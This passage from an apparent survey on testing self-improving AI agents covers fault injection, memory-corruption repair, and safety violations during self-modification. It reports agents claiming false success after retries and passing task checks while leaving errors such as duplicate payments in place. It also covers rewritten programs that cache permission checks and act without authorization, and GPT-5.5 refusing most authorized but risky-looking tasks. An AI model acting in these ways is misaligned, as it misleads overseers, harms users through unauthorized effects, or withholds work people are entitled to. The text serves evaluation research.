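A cut-off mean still understates how long the worst cases take. When the stream-processing experimenters killed four parts of Kafka Streams at once, it failed to recover within the five-minute window after four of ten failures. They counted each of those four as five minutes and noted that a complete recovery could take longer. Any report of a cut-off mean should therefore also give the deadline and the share of runs that had not recovered by then.

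### Did an autoresearch study leave out its failures?

*Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (Au, Acherjee et al., 2026) studies agents that write machine-learning programs. One of them, AIDE, searches a tree of program versions. Information about errors isn't shared between branches, so the agent can run into the same bug dozens of times. The researchers added a "debug consultant", a shared list of errors and working fixes that goes into the prompt for every later program. They ran AIDE with and without it on nine prediction contests, ten times each, using GPT-5-mini and a limit of two hours per run.

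The study counts consecutive failing programs as one streak and a single working program afterwards as recovery. With the consultant, AIDE recovered from 96.8% of its streaks, after an average of 1.40 attempts. Without it, AIDE recovered from 86.2%, after an average of 6.43.

The published counts show that these averages omit the streaks that never ended. In the contest labelled S5E8, AIDE without the consultant wrote 392 failing programs, with a recovery rate of 78.3% and an average of 19.39 attempts. The smallest number of streaks that gives this rate is 23, with 18 ending in recovery. At that average, 23 streaks would contain about 446 failing programs, more than AIDE wrote, while the 18 that ended in recovery would contain about 349, which is within the total.

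In this case the omission hardly matters. The published percentages correspond to 305 streaks without the consultant, 42 of which never ended, and 532 with it, 17 of which never ended. Dividing all failing programs by all streaks gives an average of 6.7 failing programs per streak without the consultant and 1.4 with it. These are minimums because the time limit cut the unfinished streaks short. The advantage also appears in a simpler count of runs. Of the 90 runs without the consultant, 17 produced no valid submission, while every run with it produced one.

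It is harder to tell how much of the gain comes from learning. The bugs arose naturally, so the two versions of AIDE faced different ones, and no fault was injected that could mark the start of recovery. The first program worked in 69% of runs with the consultant and 3% without it. A list that starts empty cannot improve the first program, so some of the benefit probably came from information the agent had before its first error. Injecting a fault that is new to both versions would allow a fairer comparison.

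### Adding up the lost performance

Recovery time doesn't measure how badly an agent performs before it recovers, but performance loss does. In the earlier example, Agent A falls from 0.80 to 0.40 for five periods and then holds at 0.76. Agent B also starts at 0.80 but falls only to 0.60 and stays there.

Agent A loses 0.40 in each of the first five periods, for a total of 2.0, and 0.04 in each period after that. Agent B loses 0.20 in every period.

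| Periods since the fault | Loss of Agent A | Loss of Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 2.20 | 2.00 |
| 11 | 2.24 | 2.20 |
| 12 | 2.28 | 2.40 |
| 20 | 2.60 | 4.00 |

Agent B has a smaller loss than Agent A in a test of ten periods but a much larger one in a test of 20. The ranking reverses between periods 11 and 12. A short test therefore favors Agent B on loss, even though only Agent A ever recovers with a threshold of 0.75.

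The right test length depends on how long the fault would last in practice. If the owner of a broken tool normally repairs it within a week, a week's loss is the relevant figure. If nobody else will fix the fault, the test should be long enough to show the lasting gap. It is best to publish the loss for every period so readers can see where the ranking changes.

The agent's expected performance without the fault may also rise during the test, because a healthy self-improving agent keeps learning. Suppose Agent A would have reached 0.90 by period 20. Its score of 0.76 is then 0.14 too low, not 0.04, even though its performance has been steady since period 6. If the agent ends up better than it would have been without the fault, the gap is negative and should reduce the total. A tester who sets negative gaps to zero will find a loss even when there is none, because random variation no longer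 cancels out.

### Finishing the task and undoing the damage

Xu's experiments show how an agent's software can pass one test of recovery and fail another. Suppose an agent updates a support ticket, and the program crashes before recording whether the update succeeded. The program may make the update twice if it tries again, but it may be wrong if it assumes the update succeeded. Engineers often prevent duplicate updates with idempotency, which means that repeating a request has no further effect.

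The full version of Xu's software gives each action an identifier so that the ticket system can recognise a repeat. It also keeps a ledger of planned and completed actions. After a crash, it checks the ticket system to find out what happened, a step called reconciliation. Xu scored the results using an independent record of every change to the tickets.

In 200 crashes and repeated requests, the full version never made a change twice, while each of three simpler versions did so in 117 cases. When Xu turned off only the reconciliation, the software still made no duplicate changes, but in all 100 crashes that came just after a change, it could not determine whether the change had happened. When Xu removed the ledger and its related functions, the software recovered in 200 of 300 trials, compared with 300 of 300 for the full version.

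This protection slowed the system, with the full version handling about one-seventh as many actions per second as the simplest. The trials replayed stored model responses from only 24 cases, so the large counts do not represent hundreds of independent situations. The trials test the software around a fixed model, not the model's judgement.

Models can also finish a task without repairing an earlier error. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) collected 129 errors that agents had made in simulated tasks and had 12 models continue from just after each error. In the AppWorld tasks, 84 continuations passed the task's own test, but 40 of them left the original error in place, including cases with a duplicate payment. In a set of customer-service tasks, by contrast, Llama-3.3-70B corrected 10 of 38 errors when it received a repair plan but never achieved what the user wanted.

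In another set of tasks, 13 of the 84 runs that corrected an error with the help of a plan later undid the correction. A holding period is therefore useful when measuring the state of the data as well as the success rate.

Retries can lead to more false reports of success if the agent has no good way to test its results. *Selecting and Composing Agent Design Patterns* (2026) found that adding retries to a map-publishing system raised the number of scenario types with false reports of success from eight to ten. The retries got past a temporary publishing error, and the system then reported success without checking whether the map was usable.

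A tester can check whether an agent has undone the damage by comparing the final state with the state before the fault, but some changes don't show on the screen. In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) tested recovery in agents that operate a computer by mouse and keyboard. They took a successful run, led the agent off course partway through, let it try to return to the earlier state, and then replayed the remaining actions of the successful run. If these no longer produced the right result, the agent had not restored the state, even if the screen looked the same. With a self-improving agent, the tester also has to check its saved notes and skills, because they can preserve the error after everything else is back to normal.

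### Tests that start from a failed run

A tester can start an agent from the state left by another agent's failed run instead of injecting a fault. Letta's *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025) describes an early test of this kind. Letta, a company that builds agents with long-term memory, had gpt-4o-mini attempt command-line tasks from a benchmark called Terminal-Bench and kept only the failed runs. Five stronger models then had to complete the tasks from where those runs ended.

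The models averaged 26.3% on Terminal-Bench with a clean start and 11.2% when they started from gpt-4o-mini's failed runs. Claude 4 Sonnet had the best clean score, 34.8%, but ranked third at recovery, while GPT-5 ranked first at recovery despite a clean score of 20.2%. Part of the drop in the average may come from the choice of tasks, because the tasks that gpt-4o-mini failed are probably harder than average, and Letta does not state that the clean scores cover only those tasks.

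A second comparison avoids this problem by varying only what the new agent knows about the failed run. Models did best when they saw only the files and settings left behind, worse with a summary of the earlier actions, and worst with the full history.

Clean scores have risen a lot since then. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 87.64% on a later version of the benchmark. Recovery was still rare in the SecondChance tests of November 2026, which used different tasks. The best model, GPT-6.1-sol, recovered completely in 16% of its runs without help and 27% with a repair plan. The standard for complete recovery was strict. The model had to correct the error, leave other protected data intact and finish the task. In tasks with a user, it also had to tell the user about the error.

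These low figures include errors that no agent could have fixed. Dokme and colleagues showed that 57 of the 129 errors had a fix and 15 did not, but they could not determine whether the other 57 did. For the errors known to have a fix, the best model completed 54% of recoveries with a plan in the two sets of tasks that all 12 models attempted.

SecondChance also helps explain Letta's result about the history. Across all models, the share of errors corrected was about 2% whether the model had no help, a notice that something was wrong, or the location of the error. A repair plan raised it to 11%. Most models evidently needed to know what to do, and more information about what had gone wrong helped them little. GPT-6.1-sol was an exception. In the customer-service tasks, each additional piece of information raised its share of corrected errors, from 24% without help to 42% with a plan.

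*ContinuityBench* controls for task difficulty. It first runs a task without interruption, then interrupts the same task at a chosen point and has the agent resume with varying amounts of information about the earlier work. A tester could use any of these designs on a self-improving agent by giving it the same kinds of failed starts before and after a period of learning. Recovery-Bench and SecondChance did not do this, so their results show how well models recover but not whether they get better at it.

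### Reports from real use

*Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) looked for public evidence of recovery in 50 agent systems. Twelve were research prototypes, and the rest were coding agents and other software for running agents. The review covered eight mechanisms, such as resuming from a saved point, undoing changes and asking for human approval. It found 128 reports of a mechanism being used in real work, counting at most one per mechanism in each system. Of these, 19 described full recovery, 54 partial recovery and 45 failure, and ten were unclear.

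Mechanisms that restore an earlier state performed worst. Resuming from a saved point led to full recovery in one of 27 reports, and undoing changes did so in one of 15. Logs performed better, with seven full recoveries and no outright failures in 25 reports, because they helped people find and repair the problem themselves.

These numbers are not failure rates, because for 98 of the 128 reports the only evidence from users came from GitHub issues, which people mostly write when something breaks. Language models also did the initial coding of the evidence, although Hapuarachchi checked every final label.

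The reports are more useful as a source of faults to inject. One user of the coding agent Aider undid a bad edit and lost their own unsaved work with it. In another agent, Kilo Code, the undo function reversed the main agent's changes but not those of its helpers. Some agents resumed a session without its settings, or only after the user deleted old lock files by hand. A tester can reproduce each case and check whether the agent restores everything it should without destroying anything else.

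## Faults in the memory and skills the agent carries forward

A false entry in an agent's memory can cause failures for as long as the agent keeps it. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-support agent that had correctly stored a 30-day refund window in its case summary. The experimenters changed the figure to 45 days when the agent updated the summary. Later in the session, the agent read the summary, based claims and answers on it, and wrote further entries. The faulty update and everything that depended on it eventually came to 21 entries and steps.

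A false note is hard to remove once the agent has condensed it into a summary or turned it into a skill, because deleting the note leaves the false content in those copies. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents with lasting state, cites a benchmark that tests whether a change to one memory entry reaches the entries that depend on it. Memory systems scored 3% on one of the benchmark's tasks and 1% on another.

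A false entry can also outlast the evidence against it, because the agent often keeps a short note and discards the tool replies or search results the note was based on.

### Corrupting an entry and following it

Wang and colleagues built 150 cases in shopping, travel and customer support, with four kinds of memory fault. The first is a wrong value, such as a preference for red shoes when the customer prefers black. The second is a stale entry left by a failed update, such as when a customer now wants business class but the memory contains only the old preference for economy. The third is an entry that belongs to a different user, and the fourth is a summary that misstates its sources.

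When the fault is a wrong value, the injector also rewrites the recorded step that created the entry, so the agent's history agrees with its memory. This suits a test of repair, but in a test of detection it removes a clue the agent might have used. The tester should therefore decide whether to leave the original step readable.

These cases involve facts and preferences, but the same method works for skills. The tester can change one line of a stored procedure and log every later task that runs it.

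Suppose a tester corrupts a memory entry after task 10 of 40. Over the next 30 tasks, the agent retrieves the entry 12 times and fails five tasks that an otherwise identical agent with the correct entry completes. It also writes two summaries that repeat the false value. If the repair deletes only the original entry, the false value remains in both summaries. Testers can find such copies more easily by text search if the false value is unusual. To find paraphrased copies, they need a log of which older entries the agent used each time it wrote a new one.

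The tester should also report injections that do no harm. Wang and colleagues kept a case only if the fault changed the final answer and had at least one other effect. Their cases therefore show how well repairs work, but not how often a false memory causes a failure.

### When the corruption happens

In *Don't Lose the Thread*, Zhu, Liang and colleagues (2026) corrupted an agent's notes at different moments in otherwise successful runs. The agent searches the web to answer questions from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. The agent has one tool for storing its plan and the facts it has confirmed, and another for clearing the conversation. After clearing it, the agent continues with only its instructions, the question and its notes.

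When the experimenters changed the plan just after the agent had written it, the agent followed the false plan to the end. The agent had not yet gathered any evidence that could contradict the plan. When they changed a confirmed fact several steps after the agent had stored it, the agent often noticed, because the original search results were still in the conversation. But when they changed a fact the agent had stored before clearing the conversation, the agent never recovered.

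The study is small and qualitative, and it gives no detection rates. Zhu and colleagues say that corruption after clearing is undetectable in principle, but that is too strong. The agent had no reason to look the fact up again, but it could have done so by searching the web.

These notes last for only one question, so the agent is not self-improving. But after this agent clears its conversation, it has its notes without the evidence behind them, and a self-improving agent starts each new task in much the same position. A tester should therefore corrupt some entries while the original evidence is still available and others after the task has ended.

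Zhu and colleagues suggest storing a pointer to the evidence with each fact so the agent can recheck it. They did not test this, but Ding and colleagues cite an experiment that supports it. In that experiment, a memory that kept an outdated conclusion without its source did worse than an empty memory, and storing the source first fixed the problem.

### Repairing what depended on the entry

The method that Wang and colleagues propose, dependency-guided rollback, begins after someone has identified the false entries. It has five steps.

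1. Build a graph of the session that links the user's messages, the agent's steps and its memory entries. The links come from a log in which each step lists what it used.
2. Follow the links forward from the step that created the false entry, or from the entry itself if no recorded step created it. A later step with no such link does not count as affected.
3. Check whether each affected item has independent support. It can stay if at least one source outside the affected group also supports it.
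4. Plan the repair. Delete the false entries, withdraw unsupported copies of their false facts, and mark unsupported steps as invalid. Then select the steps needed for a new final answer.
5. Run those steps again in their original order with the repaired memory, repeating tool calls where necessary.

In the refund case, the 21 affected items included four other memory entries, which the method kept because they had independent support. It deleted the false summary, reran the update that had produced it, and then reran the steps that led to the answer. The new summary and the new answer both gave 30 days.

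Wang and colleagues compared this method with several others on all 150 cases, using GPT-4o. After each successful repair, they loaded the repaired memory into a fresh agent and asked the last question again. The third column, calculated from their published rates, gives the share of all cases with a correct answer both times.

| Repair method | Correct after repair | Correct both times | Sound memories kept | Model calls |
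|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear all memory | 41% | 33% | 0% | 4.0 |
| Delete memories the agent had used | 34% | 19% | 79% | 4.1 |
| Rerun affected steps, leave memory alone | 61% | 40% | 99.7% | 4.7 |
| Follow a repair plan by a language model | 77% | 68% | 100% | 9.8 |
| Dependency-guided rollback | 85% | 63% | 100% | 5.7 |
| Rollback that reruns every step it can | 84% | 78% | 100% | 24.0 |

Dependency-guided rollback gave the most correct answers immediately after repair, but the language model's plan produced more lasting repairs. Rerunning every possible step did better than both, but took about four times as many model calls. With two other models, dependency-guided rollback matched or beat the language model's plan on lasting repairs (67% to 66% with Gemini-3.6-Flash and 62% to 49% with Qwen3.6-27B). Each figure comes from a single run of the benchmark, so small differences mean little.

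Stale entries caused 25 of the 34 repeat failures after dependency-guided rollback, probably because deleting the old preference does not restore the new one. Unless the repair also reruns the failed update, the agent can answer correctly in the repaired session but have no correct preference to retrieve next time.

The benchmark hardly tested the removal of copies, because 141 of the 143 entries that might have needed withdrawal had other support. The method withdrew none of the 143. The support check is also lenient, because it can keep a plan that sets both a destination and a budget even if the plan's one sound source supports only the destination. Removing the check raised the share of correct answers after repair from 85% to 88% but lowered the share of sound memories kept from 100% to 98.6%.

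### Why deleting three false memories was not enough

A second set of 50 cases shows more clearly why deletion can fail. In one, the agent had to name a button that appears when a user opens an article in ServiceNow, a workplace software system. The correct label was "Attach to Private Task", but three memories contained "Add to Private Task" instead. One was a record of the page's contents, another was an observation drawn from it, and the third was a short answer ready for reuse.

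Clearing the whole memory removed all three false entries, but the agent then answered "Edit". Deleting only the memories it had used led to the same answer. The false entries had replaced the correct evidence, so deletion left the agent without the evidence it needed to work out the label. The language model's repair plan also deleted all three entries, but the agent still gave the old wrong answer, possibly because the false label survived in an earlier step.

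Dependency-guided rollback deleted the three entries and repeated the lookup of the article page. The agent then wrote three correct memories and gave the right answer. Rerunning the affected steps without changing the memory also produced the right answer, but the false entries remained. A test that checked only the answer would have given both repairs the same score.

Of the 50 cases, 45 had between two and four false memories. Dependency-guided rollback recovered 68% of the 50, compared with 10% for deleting the memories used and 6% for clearing all memory.

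### How much a repair may lose

Few developers of agents with lasting memory have measured recovery in this way. Ding and colleagues classified 435 works published up to June 2026 and found only 27 with any mechanism for rolling back changes. None of the 27 reported how often recovery succeeded, how much state it lost and what it cost. The count of 27 is an estimate, since two people who independently classified a sample agreed on only 11 of the 19 works that either had marked as having rollback. Even if the true number were several times higher, rollback would still be much less common than retrieval, which 269 works covered.

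Database operators set limits on these losses in advance. The recovery-point objective limits how much recent work can be lost, usually stated as the time between the last recoverable state and the failure. The recovery-time objective limits how long it can take to get the system working again.

When a self-improving agent loses work, it can also lose what it has learned. Suppose an agent backs up its memory every 20 tasks. An entry is corrupted during task 45, but the corruption isn't detected until after task 100. The backups from tasks 60, 80 and 100 all contain the false entry, so the agent has to restore the one from task 40 and loses everything it learned in the last 60 tasks. If the memory had instead become unreadable after task 99, the agent could have restored the backup from task 80 and lost only 19 tasks of learning. Testers should therefore measure the loss from silent corruption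 as well as from crashes, because the detection delay determines how many backups are usable.

### Repairing a task and learning a lesson

Even a complete repair doesn't show that the agent will handle the next similar failure better. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues measured repair and performance on later, similar failures separately in *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026). They tested three systems that keep the model fixed and change its stored lessons, its skills or the guidance in its surrounding software. The experiments used ten models, though not every model with every system, and covered household tasks, customer service, online shopping and web navigation.

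Each agent started with an empty memory and worked through tasks that its model had already failed three times. It could learn only from further failures, and it received no scores or correct answers. After each update, it retried the failed task. At intervals, the researchers froze its memory and tested it on new tasks, including 134 household tasks and 100 customer-service tasks.

The agents repaired some of their earlier failures but improved little on new tasks, and some got worse. Extending the household series to 800 tasks did not produce sustained gains. These failures arose naturally, but the same design would work with injected faults. A retry can succeed by luck. An agent that completes a task 20% of the time still has a 41% chance of failing it four times in a row. The tester should therefore also retry each task without the new lesson, as a control.

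Many of the lessons were wrong. With Qwen3.5-27B, between 31% and 53% of the updates the researchers reviewed identified the wrong cause, depending on the system and the type of task. With GPT-5.6 Sol, which was tested on only one of the systems, the range was 25% to 39%. Other updates turned a correct observation into an overly broad rule. For example, one agent noticed that it had to go back before starting a new search, but stored a rule to go back from every results page.

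The researchers removed wrong lessons by keeping only those they had checked by hand, then tested five combinations of model, system and task type. Repairs of the original tasks improved modestly in all five, but in four the agent ended up no better on new tasks than with no lessons at all. Many correct lessons were too closely tied to the task that had produced them.

Learning from successful runs led to larger gains on new tasks than learning from failures, even when the agents learning from failures also received scores or extra time to investigate. But the successes came from tasks the model had completed in all three attempts, and the failures came from tasks it had never completed, so task difficulty may explain some of the difference.

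### From diagnosis to avoidance

In *BenchTrace*, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) controlled which failures an agent could learn from. They collected 1,821 recorded runs from six kinds of task and labeled the important mistakes. A model had to say whether a run contained a failure, then find the steps where it occurred and explain the cause. Two 2025 models, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B, got all three right in fewer than 30% of runs.

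Diagnosis was the main bottleneck. Both models correctly judged whether there was a failure about 94% of the time, but this figure is weak evidence about their rate of false alarms. The researchers had selected runs that contained new failures, so a model that always reported a failure would probably also have scored well.

A second test measured whether agents used what they had learned. Each agent received the record of one failure, followed by up to nine records without that kind of failure. The researchers then placed the agent in another run, just before a similar mistake would occur, and checked whether it avoided the mistake. Every agent saw the same past failure and had the same chance to repeat it.

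In a set of text adventure games, agents avoided a past mistake much less often after nine unrelated records than after none. When the past failure came from a different game, every learning method scored below an agent that learned nothing, even with no unrelated records in between. This gap shrank as the agents saw more varied records. A tester should therefore vary both the number of tasks since the fault and how closely the new task resembles the old one.

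For mistakes made at a single step, agents avoided a repeat in 48.5% of cases when the model had detected, located and explained the original failure correctly, and in 37.3% of other cases. Huang and colleagues also report a rate of 34.6% across all cases where the model had found the right steps, whether or not its explanation was correct. From the published counts, the rate when the model found the right steps but explained the failure wrongly is about 21%. A confident wrong explanation may be worse than none, or the failures that are hardest to explain may also be the hardest to avoid. To distinguish between these possibilities, a tester could give the agent the correct explanation in a random half of the runs and compare how often it repeats the mistake.

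## Counting safety violations while the agent changes itself

The false payment reminders in the Venmo example still count as violations after the repair. Counting such violations takes extra care with a self-improving agent, because by the end of the test the agent may have replaced the program that caused them.

### Writing down what the agent may do

The tester first lists the permitted effects for each kind of request and each state of the environment. An effect is anything that changes the world outside the agent or discloses information, such as a payment, a deleted file or a message to the wrong person.

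The violation count can depend heavily on how the tester reads an ambiguous rule. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) examined a customer-service agent that did not change itself and whose policy required the customer's confirmation before any change to a booking. If every change needs its own "yes", 66.3% of the agent's 353 data-changing calls broke a rule. If one "yes" can cover several changes announced together, the figure is 36.8% for the same runs. The tester should choose a reading before the first run or publish both figures.

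The effects of an agent's actions have to be recorded outside the agent. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes 210 tasks on simulated services that log every tool call, every record an agent opens and every message between agents. The scoring rules stay hidden until the run is over. The log covers the whole run because an agent can reach the right final state after opening a file it wasn't allowed to see. The agents in these tests, which did not change themselves, mostly chose reasonable tools but often used them on the wrong records, so a list of forbidden tools would not have been enough.

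Fixed rules are safer than a language model for deciding what counts as a violation. Yu and colleagues compared their rule-based checker with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 159 calls, and the two disagreed on 77. Of these disagreements, 43 came from different interpretations of a rule. Another 30 came from factual errors by the model, such as treating a 23-hour-old booking as too old for a 24-hour cancellation window. The checker missed a violation in three cases, and one case remained unresolved.

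Task scores cannot replace a count of safety violations. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) found procedural faults in 27% to 78% of the runs that a customer-service benchmark had scored as successes, depending on the model and the type of task. A language model made most of these judgements, and the faults included unanswered questions as well as broken rules, so the share of runs with a safety violation is probably lower.

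### Giving credit for permitted work

An agent can avoid all violations by refusing every task. *AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) therefore measured both safety and task completion, using matched versions of the same task, some of which looked risky but were authorized, while others looked routine but were unauthorized. GPT-5.5 behaved safely on 99.5% of the routine-looking unauthorized tasks but completed only 28.7% of the risky-looking authorized ones. An "uncensored" version of Qwen3.8-27B behaved safely on only 66.4% of the unauthorized tasks but completed 90.2% of the authorized ones. A violation count alone would rank GPT-5.5 far ahead and would not show that it failed to complete most of these authorized tasks.

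*SwarmSafe-Delta* (Zhu, 2026) replays one chosen action in two simulated worlds that differ in a single fact, such as whether a manager has approved a payment. The same action can count as useful work in one world and as a violation in the other. In one experiment, a team of other agents advised the agent that acted. Hiding the advice cut violations from 21.4% to 1.0%, but the agent also completed less of the permitted work.

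A violation rate per action has a similar weakness, because it doesn't show how often the agent acts. When Yu and colleagues added a gate that blocks rule-breaking calls, violations fell from 234 in 353 calls to three in 116, partly because the agent made fewer calls. They therefore also measured safe completion, the share of runs that finish the task without a violation, which rose from 32.4% to 47.6%. A tester should report the number of violations, the number of actions and safe completion together, with severe violations on a separate line.

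### The cached permission check

All of those agents remained unchanged. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tracked safety violations across successive versions of programs that language models rewrote.

The main example is an agent that checks permission before every protected action. The check costs 12 units and the action costs one. To save money, a new version of the program stores the result and checks again only when the version number of the user's access token changes. Looking up that number costs one unit, so a repeated action now costs two units instead of 13. The new version passes every test.

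The service then introduces delegated permission, which lets a user's access depend on someone else's grant. If that grant is revoked, the user loses access, but the version number of the user's own token stays the same. Because the number hasn't changed, the optimized program reuses its stored answer and keeps acting without permission. The original program still works correctly because it checks permission every time.

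All later versions descend from the original program, called the founder. The version in use is called the current program. In each generation, a language model called the editor receives one program and proposes two candidate versions. A validation gate tests the candidates and rejects any that fail. Some systems also keep an archive of earlier programs with their test scores, and can return to any of them. This counts as self-improvement here because later generations inherit the programs the editor writes, even though the editor's weights never change.

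Let w(g) be the program selected in generation g, and let A(g) contain whichever of the current program and its two new versions pass the tests. The usual rule, which Zhang and colleagues call the keep rule, is

w(g) = the best-ranked program in A(g), if at least one passes;
w(g) = w(g−1), if none passes.

The second line lets a program that has just failed its safety tests stay in use.

The tasks cover session access, file writes inside a permitted folder, approval of tool use and a simulated user's consent. Each test is a stream of requests mixed with events such as revocations. The environment determines what is permitted from its own current state and logs every protected action, whatever the program reports. A program is safe if it causes no unauthorized effect, and fully correct only if it also completes all the permitted work.

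### When permission comes to depend on something new

Three editors, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3 Coder, each optimized programs in 24 histories, with all the initial tests in force from the start. After four generations, the experimenters made permission also depend on an upstream grant or on how the service classified the resource, a dependency that no earlier test had covered.

Under the new rules, 22 of GPT's 24 programs were unsafe. Every frozen founder remained fully correct, so the tasks were still possible and the optimization had caused the failure. Sonnet's programs caused no unauthorized effects but often failed to do permitted work, and Qwen's remained correct. Over all 72 histories, 22 programs were unsafe and another 21 failed in some other way. Counting only violations would have missed those 21.

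Zhang and colleagues began with 8 histories per editor and added 16 after looking at the results, which can bias a study. This hardly matters here because GPT's programs were unsafe in 7 of the first 8 histories and 15 of the next 16.

GPT could repair the problem easily. When the system kept editing the current program and applied the new tests, it selected no unsafe program in any later generation. Problems arose when the system chose programs from an archive by their old scores. The system has to choose one program to edit and one to run, and it can recheck either choice against the new tests. The table shows the 72 histories after six more generations with each combination of rechecks.

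| Rechecks what it edits | Rechecks what it runs | Unsafe, original tests | Fully correct, original tests | Unsafe, independent tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 22 | 32 | 23 |
| Yes | No | 22 | 32 | 23 |
| No | Yes | 0 | 72 | 2 |
| Yes | Yes | 0 | 72 | 0 |

The "original tests" include the ones added for the new dependency. The independent tests use combinations of events that were not available to the editors or the gate.

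Rechecking only the program to be edited made no difference to what ran. The editor worked from safe code, but the system kept running the old, high-scoring program. In the first two rows, unsafe programs ran in 132 of 432 generations, and in 123 of those the editor had just produced a version that passed. Rechecking the program that ran removed every unsafe deployment on the original tests, even when the editor was still working from unsafe code. This recheck required 23% more test runs per history.

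### Old scores that outrank a correct program

Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with parts of two existing systems that evolve code, OpenEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine. GPT and Sonnet edited programs in 48 histories, and the new dependency appeared after the eighth edit. Selection by old scores kept unsafe programs in 22 of the 48 histories through the hundredth edit. GPT produced all 22 of these histories, and each one's archive contained a correct program.

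In one history, the program from the third edit cached permission as described above. Its stored score was 0.108, but it would have scored zero under the new tests. The archive already held correct programs from the ninth and 13th edits, but the system selected by old scores and chose the program from the third edit every time. When the experimenters refreshed the scores, the system switched to the program from the 13th edit before the editor made any further changes.

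Over 60 edits, refreshing the scores reduced unsafe final programs from 22 to 0 on the original tests and raised fully correct ones from 7 to 48. On the independent tests, unsafe programs fell from 25 to 3.

Zhang and colleagues supplied the authorization tasks and the rule that picks a program to run, so the result does not show that either system runs unsafe code in normal use. But the three functions they took from the Darwin Gödel Machine do not refresh old scores when the tests change, so anyone who builds on such an archive would have to add that step. A tester can check for this step by changing a rule mid-test and recording which program runs next.

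The same concern applies to physical systems. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) notes that an update can change the scale a robot uses to express its movements, so a safety limit stated in the old scale would need rechecking.

### When every candidate fails

Old scores can let a known failure persist, and under the keep rule, one can also persist when the task has not changed.

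To isolate this effect, the experimenters took 42 programs that had become unsafe in earlier runs and asked GPT and Sonnet to propose two repairs each for every program. In most cases at least one repair passed. The current program and both proposals failed in six cases with GPT and eight with Sonnet. In all 14, the keep rule left the unsafe program running, while a fallback rule that ran the founder instead was safe, given the same proposals and test results.

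A longer experiment, which followed 198 histories for 12 generations, shows that such failures can persist even when the gate detects them. From the fourth generation onward, the gate used all its tests. Unsafe programs still ran in 346 generations after that point, because the keep rule reran programs the gate had rejected. Qwen accounted for 345 of the 346, which came from only a few starting programs, so the count is weak evidence of how common the problem is.

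### Safe at the end and safe throughout

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error, have long worried about agents causing harm while they learn. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) is a set of simulated environments for measuring whether agents respect safety limits during training. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei) gives the example of a robot, which should never injure people while it explores. A common measure is therefore the average rate of unsafe steps over all of training.

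Studies of self-improving language-model agents more often compare safety before and after the agent changes itself. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) looked for declines in safety as agents changed their models, memories, tools or workflows. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) gives the example of SEAgent, an agent that operates a computer through its screen, whose rate of unsafe completions rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. Such a comparison can show that safety declined, but not when it declined or how many violations the agent committed while it was changing.

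The same 198 histories show how much a final score can leave out. Each editor had 66 histories, and every history began with a correct program.

| Editor | Safe at the end | Safe throughout | Unsafe generations, of 792 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66 | 66 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66 | 27 | 77 |
| Qwen3 Coder | 33 | 21 | 479 |

Sonnet is as good as GPT on final safety, but unsafe programs ran at some point in 39 of its 66 histories. Nearly all of its unsafe generations came in the first three, when the gate used only half its tests. In a separate experiment with Sonnet, unsafe programs ran in 14 of 24 histories when the gate started with half its tests, and in none of 24 when it used all of them from the start.

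An unsafe generation is still a rough unit, because one unsafe program may do much more damage than another. In one consent history, the program selected in the third generation caused 15 unauthorized effects on a set of 24 test streams, and the keep rule left it running until the twelfth. If each generation serves that workload once, the total is 150 violations, compared with 15 if the system had replaced the program after one generation. With 100 times as much work in each generation, there would be 1,500 violations even if the system recovered after one generation.

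A tester should therefore record the violations and the amount of work for each generation, and separately report how many violations occurred before recovery. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) adds that risk while developing a new version should be counted separately from risk during its use. Breaking a rule in a sealed simulator harms no one, but a robot can injure someone while testing a version that is later rejected.

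Recovery may also be temporary. In one OpenEvolve history, the selected program was correct at the 20th edit, unsafe at the 63rd, correct at the 68th and unsafe again at the 93rd. These were four different programs, so the failure at the 93rd edit was a new mistake, not a return of the old one. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) therefore recommends including recurrence among the criteria for recovery.

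### Which program to repair

When a program fails, the editor can start repairing from the failed program or from the founder. Zhang and colleagues compared the two starting points on the 42 failed programs, which came from Devstral 2, GLM 4.7 Flash and Qwen3 Coder. Each editor worked on its own failures for six generations, with all the tests, the same information about what had failed, and the keep rule.

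Editing the current program left 14 of the 42 histories unsafe at the end, while editing the founder left one. When the editor had less information about the failed tests, the figures were 20 and four. Editing the founder probably works better because the founder still contains the check that the failed program has lost, so the editor does not have to work out what is missing. The experiment did not test this explanation.

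The advantage depends on which model does the editing. Qwen accounted for the largest part of it, while Devstral repaired all its programs whether it edited the current program or the founder. GPT and Sonnet each worked on all 42 programs. GPT left none unsafe with either method, and Sonnet left one unsafe when it edited the current program and none when it edited the founder.

Even when the method edits the founder, the failed program keeps running until a new version passes. Editing the founder therefore still left a faulty program running in 40 of 252 generations, compared with 112 for editing the current program.

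### Falling back, rolling back and pausing

With founder fallback, the system runs the founder whenever no candidate passes, while the editor keeps working on the failed program. In the test with 42 failures, the program that ran was fully correct in all 252 generations. The fallback also protected users while GPT and Sonnet were still making repairs. The system chooses what to run separately from what to edit, so a tester should log both choices.

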